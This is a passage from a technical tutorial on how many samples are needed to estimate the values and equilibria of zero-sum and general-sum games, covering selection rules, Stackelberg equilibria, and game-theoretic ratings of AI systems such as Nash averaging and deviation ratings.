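Estimating a single payoff to the same accuracy would take 738 samples, so making 100 estimates accurate at once only a little more than doubles the number per entry. The union bound also works when errors in different entries are correlated. If the errors were independent, multiplying the success probabilities would save only five samples per entry. If each player has 100 actions, the number per entry rises to 2,580, but the total rises to 25.8 million because there are 10,000 entries.

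Sampling every entry equally is simple but can take more samples than necessary. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* that two standard learning algorithms playing each other reach a duality gap of ε after about (m + n)/ε² rounds in an m by n game, up to logarithmic factors. The plug-in method takes about mn/ε² samples, though methods that read only part of the matrix can also take fewer.

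Actual losses can be much smaller than the worst-case 2ε bound. The Pursue–Evade game pays the row player 1 if both players choose Left, 2 if both choose Right and 0 otherwise. If each estimate is off by 0.05, the payoffs might appear to be 0.95, 1.95 and 0.05. In the equilibrium of this empirical game, each player chooses Left with probability 0.679 instead of 2/3. The row player's strategy still guarantees 0.643 in the true game, which is 0.024 below the value and well within the bound of 0.1.

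### The value, a good strategy and the right strategy

The easiest of these to estimate is the value. Maiti and colleagues study a version of this target in which the learner must return a pair of strategies whose payoff is close to the value. They call (x, y) an ε-good solution if

|v − xᵀAy| ≤ ε.

This does not require either strategy to be good. In matching pennies, a row player who always shows Heads averages exactly the value, 0, against a column player who tosses a fair coin. But the column player could gain 1 by always showing Tails.

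A small duality gap rules this out, since it limits what either player could gain. It also implies that the payoff is near the value. If neither player can gain more than ε at (x, y), and (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium, then

v ≥ xᵀAy\* ≥ xᵀAy − ε and v ≤ x\*ᵀAy ≤ xᵀAy + ε,

so every ε-equilibrium is an ε-good solution.

As the sit-out game showed, it is harder still to find a strategy whose probabilities are close to those of an optimal strategy. In a simpler case, the top row always pays 0 and the bottom row always pays η or always pays −η, whatever the column player does, and the learner does not know which. If η = 0.001, a learner with no samples can estimate the value as 0 and be off by at most 0.001, and any strategy has a duality gap of at most 0.001. But the only optimal strategy is to always play bottom if the sign is plus and always play top if it is minus. Playing each row half the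 time is equally far from both.

Choosing the right strategy here requires knowing the sign of η. If samples range from −1 to 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 7.4 million samples of the bottom row are enough to determine the sign with 95% confidence. Knowing it improves the player's payoff by at most 0.001 per game.

The two kinds of error are still related. Ito and colleagues use the fact that every zero-sum game has a constant c > 0 for which

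duality gap ≥ c × (distance of x from the optimal row strategies + distance of y from the optimal column strategies),

where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probabilities. A small enough gap therefore forces the strategies to be close to optimal ones, but what counts as small enough depends on the game. In the two-row example c is η/2, so with η = 0.001 a gap of 0.0001 still allows a distance of 0.2. In the other direction there is no such difficulty: if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a strategy within distance d of an optimal one guarantees at least v − d.

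### Why some games need fewer samples

In the worst case, finding an ε-equilibrium, or even an ε-good solution, takes at least about 1/ε² samples. Maiti and colleagues show that many games need fewer. Their bounds are instance-dependent, meaning that they use features of the particular game, and they concern algorithms that must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ on every matrix. The simplest case is a 2 by 2 game with payoffs a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row.

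If the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, its only equilibrium is mixed. The row player chooses the top row with probability p = (d − c)/D and the column player chooses the left column with probability q = (d − b)/D, where

D = a − b − c + d and v = (ad − bc)/D.

Suppose the players use estimates p̂ and q̂ instead. Each equilibrium strategy makes the other player indifferent, so an error by one player alone does not change the payoff. Only the product of the errors remains:

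payoff − v = D(p̂ − p)(q̂ − q).

After T samples of each entry, each estimated probability is off by about 1/(√T|D|). If both players use their estimates, the payoff is off by only about 1/(T|D|). In the Pursue–Evade example above, both probabilities are too high by 0.012 and D = 3, so the payoff is within 0.0005 of the value. But an opponent who knows p̂ can hold the row player to 0.643.

The learner must first establish that the equilibrium is mixed, which means finding out which payoff is larger in each row and column. This takes about 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the smallest of the differences |a − b|, |a − c|, |d − b| and |d − c|. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples per entry that an ε-good solution requires is

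min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², 1/(ε|D|)}}.

An ε-equilibrium is harder, because a player's possible gain depends on the other player's error alone and does not shrink with the product. The requirement becomes

min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², M²/(ε²D²)}},

where M is the larger of min{|a − b|, |d − c|} and min{|a − c|, |d − b|}. The minimum appears in M because an error in one direction can cost less than an equal error in the other. In Pursue–Evade, choosing Left too often costs the row player twice as much as choosing it too rarely. The algorithm of Maiti and colleagues exploits this by shifting two of the estimated payoffs slightly, so that the mixtures err on the cheaper side.

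The table gives both quantities for ε = 0.01, listing each game's payoffs in the order a, b; c, d.

| Game | D | Δ | M | 0.01-good solution | 0.01-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (1, −1; −1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Pursue–Evade (1, 0; 0, 2) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 33 | 1,111 |
| Lopsided game (1.1, 1; 0, 1.1) | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Game with a tie (1, 1; 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

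These are orders of magnitude, not sample sizes to use in practice, but they show how much the difficulty varies. The tie makes the last game as hard as any, since a tiny change in the top row can determine whether the equilibrium is pure or mixed.

A pure equilibrium that is not close to a tie is easy to learn. Once the learner knows which payoffs are larger, it knows the equilibrium actions exactly, and more precise estimates don't help. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, find the same difference between pure and mixed equilibria when one learner chooses both players' strategies over T rounds. In each round, the learner draws a payoff matrix from its current beliefs and plays an equilibrium of that matrix. In games with a single equilibrium, the total duality gap is at most a multiple of log T if the equilibrium is pure, and grows like √T if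 it is mixed. For matching pennies with noise of standard deviation 1, their formula gives a total of about 4.5√T in the long run, or an average gap of 0.045 per round over 10,000 rounds.

A learner who controls only one player cannot measure every payoff equally well, because the opponent may rarely play some columns. Zhang cites a result that a learner who keeps playing the current empirical equilibrium can fall short of the value by a total of order √T over T rounds, even in a fixed 2 by 2 game. Zhang's algorithm adjusts its mixture to the opponent's observed actions, which reduces the total shortfall to a constant times log²T for any fixed game.

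With n rows and two columns, we must also find which rows the row player uses at equilibrium. When the equilibrium is unique, both players use the same number of actions, so the row player uses at most two rows. Maiti and colleagues find them by ruling out the others, which takes about 1/G² samples per entry. Here G is the smallest amount by which an unused row falls short of the game's value against the column player's equilibrium strategy, after a rescaling that reduces the shortfall for rows whose two payoffs are far apart. Suppose we add a row with payoffs 0.7 and 0.5 to Pursue–Evade. Against the column player's equilibrium strategy it earns 0.633, which is 0.033 less than the value. Rescaling gives G = 0.031, so it takes on the order of 1,000 samples per entry to exclude the row and leave only the 2 by 2 game.

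Maiti and colleagues left larger games open. In those games, the learner does not know in advance how many actions the equilibrium uses, and the simple formulas for p, q and v no longer apply.

### Small bias with fewer samples

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, give a bound for games of any size, including those with several equilibria, but they measure error differently. If x̄ is the strategy their algorithm returns, they require that

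‖E[x̄] − x\*‖₂ ≤ ε for some optimal strategy x\*,

where E[x̄] is the average output over all the samples the algorithm might have drawn and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean distance. The total number of samples needed for an m by n game is at most of order

(mn/ε) × log(mn/ε) × K,

where K depends on the game but not on ε.

The first stage of the method finds a set of actions and a system of linear equations that determines an optimal strategy. It solves the linear program for the empirical game, solves it again with one action removed, and drops that action if the value stays the same. It then tests the other actions in the same way. The second stage solves the equations repeatedly as new samples arrive, adjusting each solution to make up for accumulated error in the earlier ones, and returns their average. K is large if removing some set of actions would reduce the value by only a tiny amount,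 or if the equations magnify small errors in the payoffs.

A 1/ε rate is consistent with the lower bound of Maiti and colleagues for ε-equilibria, because E[x̄] can be accurate when x̄ is not. For instance, a single sample of a payoff is unbiased but may be far from the true payoff. Jiang and Zhang say that getting a small gap with high probability from their result would take several runs.

Small bias is still useful if the opponent chooses y without any information about the learner's samples. The learner's expected payoff is then E[x̄]ᵀAy, so only the bias matters. An opponent who finds out x̄ can exploit the random error too.

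Which method needs fewer samples also depends on the constants. In matching pennies with stakes of 1/2 and noisy outcomes between −1 and 1, Jiang and Zhang's algorithm sets the sample size of its second stage to about 447 million at ε = 0.01. The plug-in method needs about 1.6 million samples to get a duality gap of at most 0.01 with 95% probability. By these formulas, the algorithm with the 1/ε rate needs fewer samples in this game only when ε is below about 0.00002.

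### Games that are nearly zero-sum

Few real contests are exactly zero-sum. Two poker players who pay the house a share of each pot, for example, lose money between them. Suppose the two players' payoffs in every cell add up to something between −η and η:

|Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ| ≤ η for every i and j.

We can ignore B and solve A as a zero-sum game. Let (x, y) be the solution. The row player's payoffs really are A, so that player cannot gain by deviating. For the column player, any other strategy y′ satisfies

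xᵀBy′ ≤ −xᵀAy′ + η ≤ −xᵀAy + η ≤ xᵀBy + 2η.

The outer steps replace B with −A, which adds an error of at most η each time, and the middle step holds because y is a best response in the zero-sum game. So (x, y) is a 2η-equilibrium of the real game.

Suppose the column player in Pursue–Evade loses an extra 0.1 when both players choose Right, so η = 0.1. If both players keep using the old equilibrium, in which each chooses Left with probability 2/3, the column player could gain only 0.011 by switching, compared with the bound of 0.2.

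We can halve the bound by using both matrices. Let S = (A − B)/2. Then A differs from S, and B from −S, by at most η/2 in each cell, so solving S gives an η-equilibrium. If the learner has only estimates of the payoffs, each within ε, the result is an (η + 2ε)-equilibrium. More sampling reduces only the 2ε term. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (Luo, Stich and Chatterjee, 2025) starts from the same split for a class of games with continuous strategies and solves them through a sequence of zero-sum subproblems.

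Equilibrium payoffs are also nearly unique in such games. In any equilibrium, the row player gets at least v, the value of A, and the column player gets at least −v − η, because each gets at least their security level. Their payoffs add up to at most η, so the row player gets at most v + 2η.

A game can behave like a zero-sum one even when its payoff sums are large. Kannan and Theobald, in *Games of fixed rank*, show that if Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ = uᵢ + wⱼ, where uᵢ depends only on the row and wⱼ only on the column, then the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Subtracting wⱼ from the row player's payoffs and uᵢ from the column player's gives that zero-sum game. Like the outsider's bonus in the sit-out game, these terms don't affect the players' incentives. The stag hunt, however, has sums of 8, 3, 3 and 6, and subtracting terms of this kind always leaves some cell at least 2 away from zero.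 The bound then allows each hunter to gain 2 by deviating, which is too weak to be useful when the payoffs only run from 0 to 4.

Other definitions of "nearly zero-sum" allow the sums to be any size. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017), a survey of results in combinatorial geometry, describes an algorithm for finding ε-equilibria whose running time depends on how many entries of A + B are nonzero. Kannan and Theobald use the rank of A + B, which is 0 for a zero-sum game and 1 if each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. In one of their rank-1 games, the row player picks a whole number i and the column player picks a whole number j. The row player gets 2j² − (i − j)² and the column player gets 2i² − (i − j)², so each wants to match the other. If the choices are 1, 2 and 3, matching on any of them is an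 equilibrium, and each player gets 2, 8 or 18 respectively.

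## Estimating equilibria when a game has several

A learner who has measured every payoff in the number-matching game to within 0.01 still cannot say whether the players will end up with 2, 8 or 18 each. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, noted that any two equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in other games. When equilibria give different payoffs, "estimating the equilibrium" has no single meaning. In every finite game, however, an equilibrium computed from accurate payoff estimates is an approximate equilibrium of the true game, and the proof takes one line.

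### The containment theorem

Write u for the true payoffs and û for the estimates. Suppose that every payoff of every player in the empirical game is within ε of the true one, which makes it a uniform ε-approximation. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues prove that

- every equilibrium of the true game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game;
- every 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game is a 4ε-equilibrium of the true game.

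Both parts follow from a slightly more general fact, which Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, state for any γ ≥ 0: a γ-equilibrium of either game is a (γ + 2ε)-equilibrium of the other. Let s be a γ-equilibrium of the true game, and let s′ be the profile that results when player p alone deviates. As in the zero-sum case, expected payoffs in the two games are also within ε of each other. Therefore

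û_p(s′) ≤ u_p(s′) + ε ≤ u_p(s) + γ + ε ≤ û_p(s) + γ + 2ε.

Setting γ = 0 gives the first part of the theorem. Swapping the games and setting γ = 2ε gives the second. The argument holds for any number of players and any relation between their payoffs.

The constants 2ε and 4ε cannot be smaller. Suppose a player has two actions, the opponent has only one, and ε = 0.05. If both actions have a true payoff of 0.5, estimates of 0.45 and 0.55 make the first look 0.1 worse than the second, which is 2ε. The same estimates can arise when the true payoffs are 0.4 and 0.6. The first action is then 0.1 worse than the second in the empirical game but 0.2 worse, or 4ε, in the true game. A learner who wants only one equilibrium can avoid the larger constant by returning an exact equilibrium of the empirical game, which is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game.

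The theorem requires only slightly more data than its zero-sum counterpart. The 10 by 10 game with payoffs between 0 and 1 now has 200 payoffs to estimate instead of 100. If each sample of a cell returns both players' payoffs, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require 1,798 samples per cell, compared with 1,659 in the zero-sum case.

The learner gets a weaker guarantee from these samples. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium a solver returns, and two solvers can return different ones from the same table. The learner can estimate the payoff of the returned profile to within ε, but other people may play a different equilibrium with a different payoff. The returned profile may also be far from any exact equilibrium of the true game.

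### An equilibrium that disappears

Viossat (2009), in *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?*, uses a very small game to show how this can happen.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Top–Left is an equilibrium worth 1 to each player. Bottom–Right is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone, but it is worth 0 to each. There are no others, because if the column player chooses Left with any positive probability, the row player's only best response is Top, and then the column player's only best response is Left.

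If we replace both payoffs in the bottom-right cell with −η, for some tiny η > 0, then Top is better than Bottom whatever the column player does, and Left is better than Right whatever the row player does, so only the equilibrium worth 1 remains. If we replace them with +η instead, the game has three equilibria: the two pure ones and a mixed one in which each player picks their first action with probability η/(1 + η).

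Taking more samples does not make Bottom–Right more likely to be an equilibrium of the empirical game. Suppose the errors in the estimated payoffs are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Bottom–Right is an equilibrium of the empirical game only if the row player's estimated payoff there is at least as high as in Top–Right, and the column player's is at least as high as in Bottom–Left. Each condition holds with probability 1/2, so Bottom–Right is an equilibrium in a quarter of empirical games, however many samples the learner takes per cell.

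The containment theorem still holds, since Bottom–Right remains an η-equilibrium after its payoffs change to −η. But the only exact equilibrium is now Top–Left, where each player gets 1 instead of −η. A strategy profile can therefore have a tiny Nash gap even when every exact equilibrium is far away and has very different payoffs.

The value of a zero-sum game cannot jump like this, because it never changes by more than the largest payoff error. The zero-sum game in which the table's first numbers are the row player's payoffs has value 0. Changing the bottom-right payoff to −η leaves the value at 0, and changing it to +η raises the value to η/(1 + η).

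Spurious equilibria are less of a problem than missing ones. Small errors in the estimated payoffs can remove an equilibrium entirely, but any new equilibria they create must be close to true ones. The Nash gap is a continuous function of the strategies and the payoffs, so any limit of equilibria of ever more accurate empirical games has a Nash gap of zero in the true game.

### Essential equilibria

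In 1962, W. T. Wu and J. H. Jiang defined essential equilibria, which do not vanish when the payoffs change slightly. Formally, an equilibrium is essential if, for every distance d > 0, there is some η > 0 such that every game with payoffs within η of the original has an equilibrium within d of that equilibrium. *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000) extends their work to games in which the strategies can vary as well as the payoffs.

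In Viossat's game, Top–Left is essential but Bottom–Right is not. All three equilibria of the stag hunt are essential. The two pure ones stay equilibria, unchanged, as long as every payoff changes by less than 0.5. The mixed one shifts a little. If every payoff may be off by up to 0.1, its probability of Stag can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80.

Ties like the one in Viossat's game are exceptional. He points out that for almost every game, all sufficiently close games have the same number of equilibria. Jansen proved in 1981 that in two-player games, a unique equilibrium stays unique after a small enough change. This can fail with three players, and Viossat describes a three-player game with one equilibrium in which lowering a single payoff, however slightly, produces infinitely many equilibria, all close to the original.

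Even a near-tie can make an equilibrium hard to find, because the learner does not know how close its estimates must be to count as "sufficiently close." If each player's payoff at Bottom–Right is 0.001 instead of 0, Bottom–Right is essential. But to be 95% sure of finding it, a learner whose samples vary by up to 1 in either direction must estimate payoffs to within 0.0005, which takes about 46 million samples per cell.

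Some games have no essential equilibrium. In the sit-out game, a tiny bonus for sitting out leaves the column player with only one of their many optimal strategies, and a tiny penalty leaves them with a different one. So no single equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of both changed games, but every nearby game has an equilibrium close to some member of the connected set of equilibria.

This led researchers to study which connected sets of equilibria survive small changes in the payoffs. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (2023) describes the main tool, the fixed-point index, which assigns an integer to each connected set. If the index is not zero, every nearby game has an equilibrium near the set. Bottom–Right in Viossat's game has index 0. With +η it splits into two equilibria whose indices, +1 and −1, sum to 0, and with −η it disappears.

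A set of equilibria with index zero may survive every small payoff change in one description of a game. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) shows that, for almost all two-player games with several moves, such a set fails to survive some small payoff change in an equivalent description. Game theorists can therefore use the index to tell robust sets from fragile ones in these games, but a robust set may still contain equilibria with different strategies, and a game may have several robust sets.

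### Two analysts with separate data

Suppose two analysts study the same game with separate samples, each accurate to within ε. One advises the row player and the other the column player. Each finds an equilibrium of their own empirical game and recommends their player's strategy from it.

In a zero-sum game, this works almost as well as sharing the data. The row player's strategy guarantees at least v − 2ε, and the column player's strategy holds the row player to at most v + 2ε, so the duality gap of the pair is at most 4ε. The Nash gap cannot exceed the duality gap, so neither player can gain more than 4ε by deviating. For example, if the first analyst's estimates for Pursue–Evade are 0.95, 1.95 and 0.05 and the second's are 1.05, 2.05 and −0.05, the row player chooses Left with probability 0.679 and the column player with probability 0.656. The Nash gap is then 0.023, well below the bound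 of 0.2.

In the stag hunt, the first analyst may recommend Stag and the second Hare, each of which is one player's strategy in an equilibrium. The hunter who follows the first analyst then gets 0 instead of the 3 from hunting hare. This loss does not depend on ε and would be the same if both analysts knew every payoff exactly.

If the analysts agree beforehand to recommend the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, they will both recommend Stag in the stag hunt, given reasonable estimates. But suppose two players each get 1 for choosing the same one of two doors and 0 otherwise. The two pure equilibria are equally good, so sampling error decides which one looks better to each analyst. If the errors have the same distribution for both doors, the analysts disagree half the time, however much data each has. Agreeing on a rule is not enough if the rule can select different equilibria for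 nearly identical payoff tables.

### Estimating the whole set

One way to get a definite target is to estimate the set of all equilibria by computing every 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game. By the containment theorem, the computed set includes every equilibrium of the true game, and every profile in it is a 4ε-equilibrium of the true game.

Analysts need the whole set of equilibria for some questions. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues cite the price of anarchy, which compares the best total payoff in a game with the total in its worst equilibrium. In the stag hunt it is 8/6. A method that returns one equilibrium cannot estimate the price of anarchy, since it may miss the worst one. But the price of anarchy can also jump. In Viossat's game, the worst equilibrium has a total payoff of 0 before the change to −η and 2 afterwards.

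The list can also be too coarse to be useful. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters choose Stag with the same probability t, between 3/4 and 1. Each could gain (1 − t)(4t − 3) by always hunting stag, which is at most 0.0625. So if 2ε is at least 0.0625, the list includes every such profile, even if the estimates are exact, and runs continuously from the mixed equilibrium, with payoff 3, to the equilibrium in which both always hunt stag, with payoff 4. With samples that vary by up to 1 either way, 47 samples per cell are enough to establish with 95% confidence that both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but separating that equilibrium from the mixed one on the list takes about 11,800 per cell.

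Learners can save samples by neglecting cells that do not matter for the equilibria, but this can invalidate the guarantee. An earlier algorithm stopped sampling cells that were very unlikely to be best responses. Mishra and colleagues give a counterexample to half of its claimed guarantee, showing that approximate equilibria of its empirical game may not be approximate equilibria of the true game. Their corrected versions take into account how precisely each payoff has been estimated. In experiments, these versions found equilibria of similar quality with up to 50% fewer simulator queries than a method that drops only the cells it has already measured accurately.

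Sometimes one can estimate other quantities instead of equilibria. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) identifies quantities that sampling can estimate in any game because they change by at most a fixed multiple of the payoff error. If payoffs are off by at most ε, a player's security level changes by at most ε, and the gain from deviating from a given profile by at most 2ε. Any weighted average of the players' payoffs at a given profile that gives more weight to those who are worse off also changes by at most ε. No fixed multiple bounds the change in the geometric mean of the payoffs. With payoffs of 1 and 0, an error of 0.01 in the second raises it from 0 to 0.1.

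Estimating the set of equilibria does not determine which strategy a player should choose. Economists face a similar limit when they infer payoffs from behaviour without knowing which equilibrium people play, and they often report bounds on those payoffs.

### Fixing a selection rule

A selection rule assigns one equilibrium to each game. The rules that people have proposed give quite different answers in the stag hunt.

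| Rule | Equilibrium chosen | Each hunter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | Both choose Stag | 4 |
| Best response to an opponent equally likely to do either | Both choose Hare | 3 |
| Maximum entropy (most evenly spread probabilities) | Both choose Stag with probability 3/4 | 3 |

The choice of rule depends partly on what the estimate is for. A planner who can recommend a strategy to both hunters might use the first rule, while someone predicting the behaviour of strangers might prefer the second. A method for finding equilibria is not enough by itself to settle the choice. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021) note in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* that one cannot specify in advance which equilibrium existing algorithms for finding Nash equilibria in general-sum games will return.

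Bai and colleagues study the Stackelberg equilibrium, a rule that uses the order of play. The leader chooses the action that gives the leader the highest payoff, given that the follower will see it and play a best response. If the follower has several best responses, Bai and colleagues assume the follower plays the one worst for the leader. In the stag hunt, a leader who visibly sets out after the stag can expect the other hunter to follow, so the rule selects the equilibrium worth 4. The leader's payoff under this rule is unique in every finite game, as the value is in a zero-sum game.

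Even so, in the worst case no number of samples is enough to estimate it. Bai and colleagues prove this with a pair of games. In the first, the leader can take a risk or play safe. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 1, (1 + δ)/2 | 0, (1 − δ)/2 |
| **Safe** | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |

In the first game, the follower slightly prefers Left after Risky, so the leader gets 1 from Risky and should play it. The second game swaps the follower's two payoffs after Risky and is otherwise the same. The follower now prefers Right, so the leader gets 0 from Risky and should play safe. In either game, the wrong choice gives the leader 1/2 less than the right one.

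To choose correctly, the learner must find out which of two nearly equal follower payoffs is larger. Each sampled payoff is 0 or 1, and its average is the value shown in the table. Bai and colleagues show that if δ = 1/√(13.5n), every algorithm that takes n samples makes the wrong choice in at least one of the two games with probability at least 1/3. With a million samples, this δ is about 0.00027. Taking more samples lets the learner choose correctly in that pair of games, but the same bound then holds for another pair with a smaller δ. By contrast, the Nash gap of an estimated Nash equilibrium shrinks like 1/√n in every game.

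The difficulty comes from a follower who cares very little about a choice that matters a great deal to the leader. Bai and colleagues measure it by asking how much the leader would lose if the follower might choose any action within ε of the best:

gap(ε) = (leader's best payoff against exact best responses) − (leader's best payoff against the worst response within ε of the best).

In the first game above, gap(ε) is 1/2 when ε ≥ δ and 0 when ε < δ. For a game with m leader actions and n follower actions, about mn/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to find a leader action within gap(ε) + ε of the best. The algorithm samples every cell and lists the follower actions that look nearly best after each leader action. It assumes the follower will pick the one that is worst for the leader, and chooses the leader's best action on that assumption. In the pair of games, it makes the cautious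 choice until it can tell which payoff is larger. No algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case.

In a zero-sum game the gap is always 0. A reply that is nearly best for the follower is also nearly worst for the leader, so it does not matter which of two nearly equal replies the follower gives. When the two players have identical payoffs, the gap is at most ε for a similar reason.

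Caution can also be cheap in a general-sum game, as in another example that Bai and colleagues discuss.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

When the players move at the same time, Top is always better for the row player, so the only equilibrium is (Top, Left) and the row player gets 2. A row player who can commit to a mixture does better. If the row player chooses Top with probability p just under 1/2, the column player prefers Right and the row player gets 3 + p, or nearly 3.5. At exactly 1/2 the column player is indifferent, and if they respond with Left, the row player gets only 1.5. A leader who has estimated the column player's payoffs to within 0.05 should therefore keep p just under 0.45. The column player then prefers Right whatever the errors are within that bound, and the leader's payoff is only about 0.05 lower.

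### Solutions that are unique by construction

Another approach is to define the target so that it is unique. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's optimal strategies form a convex set, so exactly one of them has the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In the sit-out game, the column player's highest-entropy optimal strategy is t = 1/3, which means choosing Heads, Tails and sitting out equally often.

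The target can be unique and still unstable. A tiny penalty for sitting out moves it from t = 1/3 to t = 1/2, and a tiny bonus moves it to t = 0. In general-sum games, the equilibria also need not form a convex set, so the rule may have to compare isolated points, which can tie. It can also select bad equilibria. In the game with two doors, it selects the equilibrium in which both players choose at random, so they get 1/2 each on average instead of 1.

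A penalty on uneven strategies removes the jumps. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, do this for symmetric zero-sum games, where the row player's payoff becomes

xᵀAy − Ω(x) + Ω(y).

Here Ω is a function with upward curvature of at least κ > 0 in every direction, such as (κ/2)Σxᵢ². The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, and if the payoff matrix changes, the equilibrium moves by at most 1/κ times the size of the change. When κ is small, the equilibrium is still unique, but small errors in the payoffs can move it a lot.

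A large κ can move the penalised solution away from equilibrium. Take the earlier example in which the top row always has payoff 0 and the bottom row always has payoff η. With the quadratic penalty, the row player chooses the bottom row with probability 1/2 + η/(2κ), as long as η is between −κ and κ. If κ = 0.1, a learner who cannot tell whether η is 0.001 or −0.001 will choose a probability between 0.495 and 0.505, which is close to the penalised solution either way. But if η is 0.05, the penalised solution plays the bottom row only 75% of the time and earns 0.0125 less per game than always playing it, even with perfect data.

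Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, similarly softens the players' choices. In the usual logit version, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), given how the others play. When λ = 0, players choose uniformly at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to exact best responses. The economic argument for it is that people make mistakes, and more often when the mistakes lose them little.

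In the stag hunt with λ = 1, the only solution is that each hunter chooses Stag with probability 0.059. Each could gain 0.16 by always hunting hare. Increasing λ reduces this error, but above about λ = 3.6 the hunt has three solutions again, so the solution is unique only while the players are fairly imprecise. We can instead start at λ = 0 and follow the solution as λ increases, which leads to a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. In the stag hunt, the path ends with both hunting hare. If a hare were worth 2 instead of 3, Stag and Hare would be equally good against a random opponent, and an error of 0.01 in the hare's payoff would determine whether the path ended at Stag or at Hare.

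### Rating AI systems

Developers who compare AI systems face the same choice of target. A common method is the Elo rating from chess, which gives each player a number and predicts the winner of a match from the difference. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes three Go programs for which this fails. The first beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat the third in every game, and the third beat the first in 60%. No single scale can represent such a cycle, and the fitted Elo ratings wrongly predicted that the first program would lose to the second and beat the third.

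Their alternative, Nash averaging, treats the results as a zero-sum game in which two imaginary players each pick a program, and the payoff measures how strongly the first player's program beats the second's. A program's rating is its expected payoff against the maximum-entropy equilibrium of this game. Because the game is zero-sum, this equilibrium is unique and copies of a program do not affect the ratings. Suppose the entrants are Rock, Paper and Scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and someone enters a second copy of Scissors. Rock's average result rises to +1/3 and Paper's falls to −1/3, but Nash averaging gives each copy half the weight Scissors had before and still rates every program 0.

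Balduzzi and colleagues also want ratings to be robust to small changes in the data. Nash averaging achieves this for the strongest programs but not always for the others. Suppose programs A and B draw against each other, while A beats C by 1 and B beats C by 0.1. The maximum-entropy equilibrium plays A and B equally often, so C's rating is −0.55. If A is slightly better than B, the equilibrium plays only A and C's rating falls to −1. If B is slightly better, C's rating rises to −0.1. The ratings of A and B barely change in either case.

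The penalised games of Ma and colleagues avoid this instability but introduce some bias. Ma and colleagues use these games to find the best AI systems for each kind of prompt or user from logs in which people compared only a few systems at a time. The penalty can also include the cost of running each system, in which case the solution reflects value for money rather than quality alone.

Many comparisons are not zero-sum. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leaderboard in which users submit prompts and judge pairs of answers is more naturally a game with three players, two who choose language models and one who chooses prompts. Nash averaging would then need a rule for choosing among equilibria, and its ratings would have to stay the same when someone enters a copy of an existing entry. Choosing the equilibrium with maximum entropy does not meet this requirement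 in such games, because copies change how the rule spreads probability.

Marris and colleagues rate each action instead of selecting an equilibrium. Their method uses coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint distributions over all players' actions from which no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Under each such distribution, an action's deviation gain is the change in the player's expected payoff from switching to that action. A linear program finds the distribution that minimizes the largest deviation gain. The method then fixes the gains that cannot be lowered further and repeats the calculation for the remaining actions. An action's final gain is its rating, which is never above zero. The ratings are unique even if several distributions produce them.

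In the stag hunt, the method finds a distribution in which both hunters choose Stag three-quarters of the time and both choose Hare otherwise, which requires a shared signal. A hunter who instead always chose Stag, or always chose Hare, would earn 0.75 less on average, so both actions have a rating of −0.75. This target is well defined even though the game has three Nash equilibria, but a hunter without a signal cannot use it to decide which animal to hunt.

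Payoff errors of at most η can move the optimal value of the first linear program by at most 2η, since each gain from deviating is a difference between two payoffs. The results of later steps can jump, because they depend on which actions the earlier steps fixed. With ties, deviation ratings can differ from Nash averaging by more than a constant, although Marris and colleagues state that the two match up to a constant in two-player zero-sum games. In the example with A, B and C, both methods rate A and B at 0, but Nash averaging rates C at −0.55 and deviation ratings rate it at −1, because the latter select the distribution that is worst for C.

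Marris and colleagues tried the method on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each chose a language model, and a third chose a task. Each of the first two players received their model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The third received the size of that difference, which rewards choosing tasks that separate the models. Four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each did well on a task where the others were weaker, such as writing code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Average scores and Elo ratings put the same models in a strict order that depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contained.

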